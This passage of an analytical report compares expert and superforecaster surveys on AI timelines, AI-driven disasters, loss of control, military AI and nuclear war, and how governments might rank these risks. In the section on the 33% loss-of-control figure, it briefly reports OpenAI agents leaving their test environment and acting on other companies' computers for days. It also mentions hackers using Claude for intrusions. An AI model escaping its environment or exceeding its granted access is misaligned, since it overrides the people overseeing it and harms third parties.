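Summarizing this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the assumption. The overall chance of human-level AI is roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers, but they show that the conditional date makes human-level AI look several years closer than the panel expects.

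LEAP also tracks how the same people's views change. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The average rating rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

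### Why the dates are so far apart

The IST and LEAP medians are 18 years apart, although the surveys overlapped in time and shared some researchers. Two of the IST report's four authors work at FRI, which also advised on the questions. The gap must come mainly from differences in who answered and what they were asked to imagine.

A much larger survey from 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, shows how much a question's wording can change forecasts. The survey drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

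An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap therefore cannot be a disagreement about technology. One likely cause is that the researchers who were asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that machines would be among the last to master. Thinking about a surgeon brings to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. The survey predates AI agents that can work alone for hours, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but there is no reason to think that people have become less sensitive to wording.

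| Survey | Who answered | What has to happen | Central year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 111 American security practitioners and experts | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | The same people, of whom 20 answered "never" | AI goes on to surpass people significantly in all domains | 2038 |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
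| LEAP, 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Other researchers in the same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

LEAP's definition is about occupations and the IST definition is about knowledge and intelligence, so the same effect may explain part of the gap between their forecasts. An AI could match a good lawyer, chemist and diplomat in knowledge and reasoning and still be unable to run a negotiation that lasts for months. An IST respondent might count that as human-level AI, but a LEAP panellist should not.

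LEAP's forecast covers only commercially available systems, which matters especially for questions about war. Military planners would worry most about human-level AI that a rival government or laboratory had built and kept secret, but such a system would not count, however much it changed the balance of power.

Unusually, LEAP's panellists predict when more than half of the panel will agree that human-level AI exists, because people will argue about whether it does. A panellist who expects the technology in 2040 but thinks most of the panel will take five more years to accept it should answer 2045.

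This method has already led the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to misreport one set of results. In the first wave, panellists predicted what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. FRI initially presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for "rapid" while giving that scenario no chance. Comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after critics explained the problem. Critics also objected that panellists had only three scenarios and could not reject them all.

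A milestone may also mean less than its name suggests. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench test by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of the superforecasters expected an early win for reasons that had little to do with skill. The human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, many questions are about weather, sport and share prices, and new AI systems take the test every two weeks. If each entry had a 1% chance of beating the human score by luck, the chance that at least one of 100 entries would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but it quotes the panellists' own explanations.

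Headlines also distort forecasts by reporting the early end of a range. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Someone can believe that and still think it probably won't arrive by then. The IST team illustrated its method with a person who sees a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2050. A journalist could accurately report that this person thinks it may come "as soon as 2028" or that it "may not come until 2050".

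Forecasts also depend on the month in which people make them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several people's published forecasts. In 2025, most of those who changed their dates moved them later, and only one, the writer Benjamin Todd, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reported slightly shorter timelines in mid-2026. These forecasters read one another's work, so when they move in the same direction, it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

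Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite the model behind that mid-2026 update and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI. Both do give similar dates, but "weakly general" AI is a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains, and LEAP's superforecasters give much later dates. A government that planned around a consensus on the early 2030s would be relying on only some of the forecasters.

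Adjusting for wording would narrow the gap between IST and LEAP, but probably not close it. The IST respondents were Americans who mostly work on AI policy, while LEAP's experts come from more varied fields. IST's median of 2032 is best read as a forecast of very capable AI by people who expect it to matter, and LEAP's late 2050s as a forecast of cheap AI that is fully competent at office work.

### Forecasts about military systems

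Few forecasts deal directly with weapons or nuclear command, and the most specific ones date from 2022. That year, IST and Metaculus put questions about AI and nuclear risk to Metaculus's "Pro Forecasters", who rank in the top 2% on the site. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The median forecast was a 20% chance that the United States would build neural networks, the type of software behind most modern AI, into its nuclear command and control by the start of 2028, and a 15% chance that China would.

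The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to bring AI into nuclear command, although the published figures seem to suggest that neither country was likely to do so and that the United States was slightly more likely. The figures differ from the forecasters' view because the change counted only if it became public by 2038, and they expected China to be better at keeping it secret. One forecaster saw a 60% chance that the United States would make the change and a 35% chance that the public would then find out, which makes 0.60 × 0.35 = 21%. For China, the same person's figures were 70% and 15%, which makes about 11%. The published figures are therefore much lower than the chance the forecasters gave to AI entering nuclear command, whether or not the public found out.

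The question remains open for another year, but events may already have settled it. In their foreword to the 2026 IST survey, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe AI spreading through the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command. They don't name particular systems, so their statement may not be specific enough to settle the question.

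The question is also out of date because the technology has changed. The forecasters considered a list of tasks that included choosing targets, planning missile trajectories and removing noise from signals. Wehsener and colleagues published in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and the list does not include using a language model to summarise warnings for an official. That is now one of the more plausible ways AI could influence a nuclear decision, and a country could start doing it without changing the answer to the 2022 question.

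The same forecasters predicted when the United States and China would each put weapons on uncrewed naval vessels, whether autonomous or remotely controlled, and use them outside tests and exercises. The median date was September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China, with a 29% chance that China would take until 2028 or longer. Some forecasters suspected that both countries had already done so secretly. They considered the technology ready because, since 2005, Israel had operated a boat that could carry a remote-controlled gun. Within weeks, Ukraine proved them right about the technology by attacking Russian warships at Sevastopol with uncrewed boats full of explosives.

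*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), a study from a peace research institute in Hamburg, surveyed 30 international experts on how mature twelve military technologies were and would become over the next two decades. Four of the technologies were AI for intelligence and command, for weapons, for cyber operations and for information warfare. The experts expected all twelve to be usable on the battlefield in the United States, Russia and China by 2040. They expected the biggest advances by 2030 in hypersonic missiles and in weapons such as lasers, rather than in AI.

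By late 2026, at least three of the four uses of AI in this forecast had already occurred. American forces had used Maven to find targets in Iran, Russia had sent V2U drones to Ukraine, and hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into organisations. These examples do not show that each of the three countries has mastered each use. A forecast of "by 2040" would have been just as correct if the systems had arrived in 2023 or 2039, so it gave governments little help with timing. The experts also answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which began the war that has done most to speed up the development of military drones.

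Many specialists think AI agents can already work autonomously and at a human level in some cyber operations. Forty-two of the IST respondents answered optional questions on cybersecurity, and large majorities judged that current AI agents can find software vulnerabilities by themselves (92%) and match human experts on specific cyber tasks (82%). The group was small and self-selected, but the breakouts of July and August soon provided evidence for its view.

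LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, came closest to a date for military harm. It covered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 25% chance that such an event would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, assuming it happens by the end of 2050. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

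Those dates are for a serious disaster, which need not be a war. Fifty deaths is a low threshold in a conflict that has already begun. The strike on the school in Minab might meet it if investigators found that targeting software had caused the strike. Most of the accidents panellists had in mind, such as a power grid failure, would involve no fighting. The answers suggest that experts expect AI to cause a serious disaster well before most of them expect human-level AI, which is a reason not to treat 2050 as the start of the danger.

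### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasts about AI from a few years ago can now be checked, and most of them were too cautious. Between June and October 2022, FRI gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants made forecasts, argued with one another and could revise their answers. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

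Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared their forecasts with AI performance on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to results like those AI systems had reached by June 2025, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Experts had put the chance of this at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%.

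Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 such forecasts, but these forecasters' errors on AI all pointed the same way, which counts against them. It counts against them less than several independent failures would, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was bound to be wrong about mathematics, reading and general knowledge together. The four results may therefore reflect one large mistake.

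Biosecurity experts made a similar error. In a separate FRI study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters, most of the experts did not expect AI to reach a specified level of ability before 2030. AI had already reached it in early 2025.

LEAP's forecasts have begun to show the same pattern. In the April and May 2026 wave, panellists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The published record had therefore risen in 18 days by 84% of the increase that the median expert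 expected over eight months.

In the same wave, the median expert predicted that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. Leading models now often finish day-long tasks, though not necessarily 80% of the time, so the experts' date of 2030 looks much too late.

Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, when he scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder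 than most, but he also underestimated progress. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

This record is a reason to move the later dates for human-level AI earlier, though it doesn't show by how much. It counts more heavily against LEAP's superforecasters than against its experts. Most of the errors concern test scores and revenue over one to three years, while LEAP's definition requires AI to master every office job at a limited cost. A model that excels at mathematics may still fail at a few of those jobs for a long time. Forecasters have also predicted human-level AI too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could.

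Experts' repeated underestimates about software don't show that they are also underestimating how soon AI will start a war, because that also depends on how armies and political leaders behave. Forecasts of such behavior have a more mixed record. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

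## How likely experts think war, loss of control and mass death are

No major survey of experts appears to include a question on how likely AI is to start a war, but experts have given probabilities for many related events. The closest is escalation between the United States and China. Others include loss of control, disasters caused by AI, and wars from any cause.

These surveys report two kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse, the share of respondents who expect an event and the probability that the middle respondent gives it. Suppose 100 experts each see a 40% chance of war. If asked whether they expect a war, all of them can truthfully say no, so the share who expect one is 0%. If every expert's estimate rises to 60%, that share jumps to 100%.

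### Whether AI makes war more likely

In the IST survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce the risk. Another 27% were unsure. Most of the 12% who chose "other" wrote that the effect would depend on things such as how the two countries used AI and which had the advantage.

Almost nine in ten of the respondents who chose a direction said AI would raise the risk, but they did not have to estimate by how much. A person who thinks AI will raise the yearly chance of a clash from 1% to 1.1% would give the same answer as one who thinks AI will raise it to 10%. Some respondents may also have been thinking of AI worsening a war over Taiwan that people started for ordinary reasons.

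Respondents were less sure how AI would change conflict in general. The largest group, 32%, was unsure, while 23% expected new conflict between great powers, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts and 15% expected no significant change. So only 42% expected more conflict, although 54% expected a higher risk of escalation between the United States and China. These results are compatible because someone can believe AI makes a war more likely and still think the war probably won't happen.

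Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also had respondents rank their three main concerns about military AI. The top concern, which 62% included in their three, was that AI would speed up military decisions beyond what human commanders could control. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second and the loss of American technological superiority third. Software failures that cause unintended escalation ranked lower.

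That lower rank is weak evidence that respondents think an accidental war is unlikely. Faster decisions are dangerous largely because they leave no time to catch a failure, so someone who feared a flash war could reasonably have chosen either answer. People may also rank a danger highly because it would be severe, or because they think it has already begun.

The 42 respondents who answered optional questions about nuclear weapons worried most about mistakes. Sixty-two percent put wrong or ambiguous AI-assisted recommendations in their top three risks, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. In written answers, they most feared accidental nuclear use, for example after a false warning during a crisis. Some worried that a weaker nuclear state would build an automated system like the Soviet Dead Hand and that it would malfunction.

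So these specialists worried more about bad advice and hurried people than about an AI with aims of its own. That fits the evidence from the field, where software already informs people who can order the use of force. But a ranking by a few dozen people does not give a probability of war.

### What the 33% for loss of control means

In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%.

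The answers clustered at the two ends of that range, so the median may describe the opinion of only a few respondents. If 45 people answered 10%, 10 people answered 33% and 45 people answered 80%, the median would be 33%, even though 90 of the 100 people gave a much lower or much higher answer. "Experts see a one-in-three chance" would be a poor summary of that group's views.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release announcing the survey, misreports the result on loss of control. According to the release, "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". But 33% was the median respondent's estimate of the probability, not the share of respondents who expected loss of control. Someone who gives it a 33% chance thinks it probably won't happen in that time.

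The published figures show that between a quarter and half of respondents expected loss of control, meaning they gave it more than a 50% chance. A quarter gave 75% or more, and half gave 33% or less. The exact share could be about a third, but the median doesn't show that. The researchers would have to count the answers above 50% to find it.

The release also describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a condition missing from the survey report's description of the question. Without that condition, the event could already have happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and spent days acting on other companies' computers before OpenAI connected the activity to them. That could count as AI operating outside human control, but it would not meet the release's condition because people stopped the agents. If respondents imagined different events,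 some of the gap between 15% and 75% comes from how they interpreted the question.

Specialists were also unsure whether operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 48% said it would depend entirely on how people had built and set up the system. Another 28% were somewhat confident that operators could regain control, and none were highly confident. About a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible.

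Neither question involved weapons, and people could lose control gradually and without violence, so the 33% is not a probability of war or even of deaths.

### Disasters and mass death

The LEAP panel's dates for an AI-driven disaster assume that one happens by the end of 2050. Panellists also estimated the chance of that, counting any event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median member of the public put it at 35%. The public is rarely so much less worried than specialists. In a 2024 study of nuclear war, the public gave the highest estimate.

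Multiplying these figures by the 50% chance that both groups gave to the disaster's coming by 2035, if it comes at all, gives the overall chance by that year:

- Experts: 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%
- Superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.50 = 35%

The same calculation with the panel's 25% chance for 2031 gives about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

These results are approximate because multiplying the panel's two median answers may not give the median of the panellists' own overall chances. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ana gives the disaster a 20% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 90% chance of coming by 2035. Ben gives 60% and 50%, and Chen gives 90% and 20%. The medians are 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. But the panellists' own overall chances are 18%, 30% and 18%, so the median is 18%. The error is large here because the people who think the disaster most likely also expect it latest.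 If they expected it earliest, multiplying the medians would give the right answer. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers and then taking the median.

War probably accounts for less than half of that 31%, since panellists ranked infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as more likely causes than military systems. They ranked transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon lower still.

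Other surveys use a much higher death threshold. All else being equal, a higher threshold must give a lower probability, because every event that kills 10 million people also kills at least 50 people.

| Who answered | What has to happen | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% |
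| Experts in an MIT-led study | AI with dangerous capabilities causes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% if current trends continue |
| American security practitioners and experts (IST) | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% |
| LEAP experts | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
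| American security practitioners and experts (IST) | AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | Most respondents gave less than 1% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT-led study, reports the judgements of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the figure at 21.5% for one of those risks, "dangerous capabilities", which includes deception, weapons development, hacking and misalignment. Surprisingly, this is higher than the 16% that LEAP's experts imply for any AI-driven disaster by 2031, even though LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower.

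Both studies set the financial threshold at $100 billion, so the number of deaths may have mattered little to either result. A very costly cyberattack could meet the threshold in both without killing anyone. The MIT-led study also counts harm that is hard to measure, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the collapse of democratic norms or privacy as examples. An expert could therefore give a high probability of "catastrophe" while expecting no deaths.

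Even so, the wording may not explain the whole difference. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The experts' answers do not imply a figure that high, because the risks overlap heavily. One cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. But the answers do suggest that these experts were more pessimistic than LEAP's, or that they judged each danger more likely because they considered the dangers one at a time.

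MIT Sloan reports that the MIT-led estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12% when experts assumed that organisations would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, five of the 24 risks stayed at 10% or more.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, the threshold of 10 million deaths excludes purely financial disasters. Forty percent of respondents gave such a catastrophe at least a 5% chance by 2050, so the median answer was below 5%. Their median for loss of control was 33%, and within only ten years. Dividing 5 by 33 suggests that respondents expected no more than about 15% of losses of control to kill that many people. This calculation is rough because it also combines medians, but it shows that most respondents did not treat loss of control as nearly the same thing as mass death.

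LEAP's definition of catastrophe has the highest death threshold of any outcome here except extinction. It requires more than a tenth of the world's population to die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, roughly 3.5% of a world population of about 2.3 billion. A war between the United States and China could therefore be the deadliest in history and still not meet LEAP's threshold.

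Panellists gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid one, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, and the median forecasts were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

The 5% by 2050 applies only if AI progress is rapid, so the panel's overall forecast depends on how likely rapid progress is. The difference between 1% and 5% does not measure exactly how much danger rapid progress would add, because governments might also race harder and trust each other less in a world with rapid progress, and those conditions could raise the risk by themselves. In their written explanations, panellists agreed that faster progress would leave less time for policy and society to adapt, but disagreed about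 whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into taking precautions.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared AI with other threats. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a catastrophe of this size from any cause a 15% chance by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the danger to AI. In the slow-progress scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Some panellists thought AI would be so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it would be hard to imagine one without it. Others thought dangers unrelated to AI remained substantial.

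### War from any cause

Estimates of war from any cause provide a baseline for these figures. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Among 401 members of the American public, sampled separately, the median was 10%.

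The number of deaths is the same as in the IST survey, and the dates are only about five years apart, so the estimates are roughly comparable. Nuclear experts gave nuclear war a probability about equal to or higher than the one security practitioners gave an AI-caused catastrophe. Few if any people answered both surveys, and specialists may overestimate the danger they study. But the comparison does not support the idea that experts in general think AI is already a greater threat to 10 million lives than nuclear weapons are.

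The nuclear experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%. They also estimated the chances of events that might lead to such a war, including inadvertent nuclear use, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches weapons in what it thinks is retaliation. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 could have caused this. The median expert gave it a 1.3% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.1%. If it happened, both would triple their estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

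This is perhaps the closest figure in these surveys to a probability that a machine's false warning starts a nuclear war. But it covers every kind of mistake, including a misread radar screen or a rumour that a president believed. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.1% to 10%.

Williams and colleagues also tested one of the theories about AI, though they did not present it that way, by asking how forecasts would change if missile submarines became easier to detect. The median respondent's estimate of the likelihood of a nuclear catastrophe did not change. This fits Fearon's view that better detection would not give an attacker enough confidence to strike. However, submarines becoming easier to detect would be a much smaller change than AI being able to find every one of them at once.

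A Chinese invasion of Taiwan worried respondents more. The median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave it 19%. Both groups thought war between Russia and the United States was less likely, at 5% and 1.8% respectively, but that it would triple the risk.

Four years ago, forecasters also estimated the chances of smaller clashes. Wehsener and colleagues reported a 27% chance that China would take military action in contested territory before 2028, with at least five deaths. The forecasters gave a 19% chance to an air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces that caused military casualties. They thought the growing use of drones made such an incident less likely, because shooting down a drone kills nobody. The 19% forecast therefore does not cover a clash in which two navies' uncrewed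 vessels sink one another, although some analysts imagine a flash war beginning that way.

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming numbers from an Atlantic Council survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists. More than 40% expected another world war by 2036, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts. Seventy percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, and 22% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon.

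These figures are shares of respondents, so they do not contradict the nuclear study. If a large majority of people think an invasion of Taiwan has a 55% chance by 2036, that majority will expect one, though the same people might give it only a 25% chance by 2030. The 40% for world war is the share of respondents who expected one, not the chance they gave it, so the median respondent did not expect one.

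Such shares can also change quickly. In the previous year's Atlantic Council survey, 48% of respondents expected nuclear weapons to be used within ten years, more than twice the share in the latest survey. The danger is unlikely to have halved in a year. Many respondents may have been nearly undecided, so a small change of mood could change their answer.

The survey's question about world war did not mention AI, so respondents who expected a war did not necessarily expect AI to cause it. Aylward and colleagues found that 58% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2036, and that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on world affairs, while 32% expected a negative one.

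### Why no single number follows

LEAP's experts imply a 31% chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2035, and one could estimate the chance of an AI-started war from that figure. If military systems cause a fifth of such disasters, and one in ten of those starts a war that would not otherwise have happened, the chance of an AI-started war by 2035 would be 0.31 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.6%. If military systems cause a third of the disasters and half of those start wars, it would be about 5%. No survey supports either set of guesses, and the estimate depends almost entirely on them.

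Both answers would also leave out some of the most likely ways AI could contribute to a war. If a president attacks because he trusts his country's AI to win quickly, people might never call the war AI-driven. A war that follows a misleading intelligence summary might look like an ordinary misjudgement, especially if the summary stays secret.

Starting from forecasts of war in general poses a different problem, because it can be hard to tell whether AI started a particular war. Suppose that in 2033 China blockades Taiwan after AI simulations convince its leaders that the United States will stay out. An American drone then fires on a Chinese ship without orders, and both governments decide to fight. AI influenced two of the decisive moments, but the dispute over Taiwan predates the AI systems involved. To decide whether AI started the war, historians would have to judge whether it would have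 happened anyway, and they could disagree even with access to every record.

The estimates can't be added together because some events could fall under more than one of them. For example, a nuclear war that followed an AI system's false warning could count as both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI-caused one.

Forecasts are very uncertain even when the question is clear. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000, a four-million-fold difference. Forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, but countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war.

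At three workshops in 2024, Kwong and colleagues gave 36 experts and skilled forecasters short descriptions of crises in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one level to the next. The levels included another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert, and the use of a nuclear weapon by an enemy or by the United States. Even with the problem split into these steps, the results showed "an extraordinary level of uncertainty".

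Such estimates can diverge partly because experts multiply the chances of several steps. If one expert gives each of four steps a 30% chance and another gives each step 60%, their estimates for the whole chain are 0.8% and 13%, so a twofold difference at each step becomes a 16-fold difference overall. A war that began with a machine's mistake would require a similar chain, and experts have even less experience of its steps.

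Forecasts that depend on a condition are especially hard to check. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew its troops from the city that November, so nobody learned whether the estimate was accurate. Most forecasts about AI and war are also conditional, predicting what leaders would do if a rival neared superintelligence or if a drone sank a ship.

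Kwong and colleagues attribute the uncertainty less to forecasting methods than to their participants' disagreement about how escalation works, including whether an enemy would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after the next 100 deaths. Surveying experts directly about AI-started war, with a careful definition, would at least show how much they disagree, but it would not establish what governments would do in the hours after a machine killed someone.

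## How the estimates affect which risks get priority

A government has a limited number of diplomats, inspectors and dollars, so it has to choose which dangers to work on first. To do that, it needs to consider how many people each danger could kill and how much money would help prevent it, as well as how likely it is.

### Combining probability, scale, timing and tractability

The usual method starts with *expected deaths*, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose there is a 30% chance that badly controlled drones kill 10,000 people and a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe kills 800 million. These numbers are invented, but the second pair is close to the LEAP panel's median expert forecast for 2050 if AI progress is slow.

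- Drones: 0.30 × 10,000 = 3,000 expected deaths
- Catastrophe: 0.01 × 800 million = 8 million expected deaths

The catastrophe scores about 2,700 times higher than the drones on this measure. To rank the drones first, someone would have to believe that the true chance of the catastrophe is less than 1 in 260,000, rather than 1%.

Timing changes the comparison. If the 30% covers the next five years and the 1% covers the next 25, the expected deaths are 600 a year from the drones and 320,000 a year from the catastrophe, so the factor falls to about 530. Priority also depends on how long a remedy takes, so a danger 15 years away is already urgent if a treaty against it would take 15 years to negotiate.

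*Tractability* is how much of a danger a given effort can remove. Suppose $100 million spent on rules for drones would halve the 30% risk and so prevent 1,500 expected deaths. Spent on the catastrophe, the same money would prevent more expected deaths only if it removed at least 1/5,300 of that risk. Removing 1/1,000 of it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, and removing 1/100,000 would prevent 80. Nobody can measure reductions that small, so two officials who agree on every probability could still reasonably spend the money differently.

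### Reasons not to rank by expected deaths alone

Estimates of small probabilities are unreliable. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon differed by a factor of four million, so an error by a factor of 2,700 is quite possible. But doubt about an estimate is not enough reason to dismiss it. If the 1% estimate and a true risk of zero are equally likely, the average risk is 0.5%, which still gives 4 million expected deaths. Anyone who puts the drones first needs to be confident that the catastrophe is extremely unlikely, or to have another reason.

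One such reason is that the method rewards exaggeration. Campaigners can move a danger up the list by imagining more victims, and no evidence can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance of something that has never happened. Also, when a long list of dangers is ranked, the top one is likely to be one whose risk experts have overestimated.

There are also reasons to prioritize harms that are already happening that the calculation doesn't include. The victims are identifiable people, and the governments that field the weapons are responsible for the harm. Officials can count civilian deaths before and after a new rule and correct the rule if it fails, but nobody can get such feedback about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

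Some measures reduce both dangers, which makes the ranking less important. An independent testing centre could catch both a drone that mistakes buses for tanks and a language model that ignores its limits. If the centre cut the drone risk from 30% to 27% and removed a thousandth of the catastrophe risk, it would prevent 8,300 expected deaths, 300 from the first reduction and 8,000 from the second. People who disagree about which danger is worse could still vote to fund it. Respondents to the IST survey complained that the American government has no independent testing capacity and has to take suppliers' claims on trust.

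### Four views of what should come first

Humanitarian organisations want governments to address current military uses of AI first. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls autonomous weapons "no longer a distant threat" because armed forces are already developing and using them. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their joint call for binding rules and warned that the risks have "intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Erskine and Miller also put current systems first, but they worry more about software that advises leaders than about weapons.

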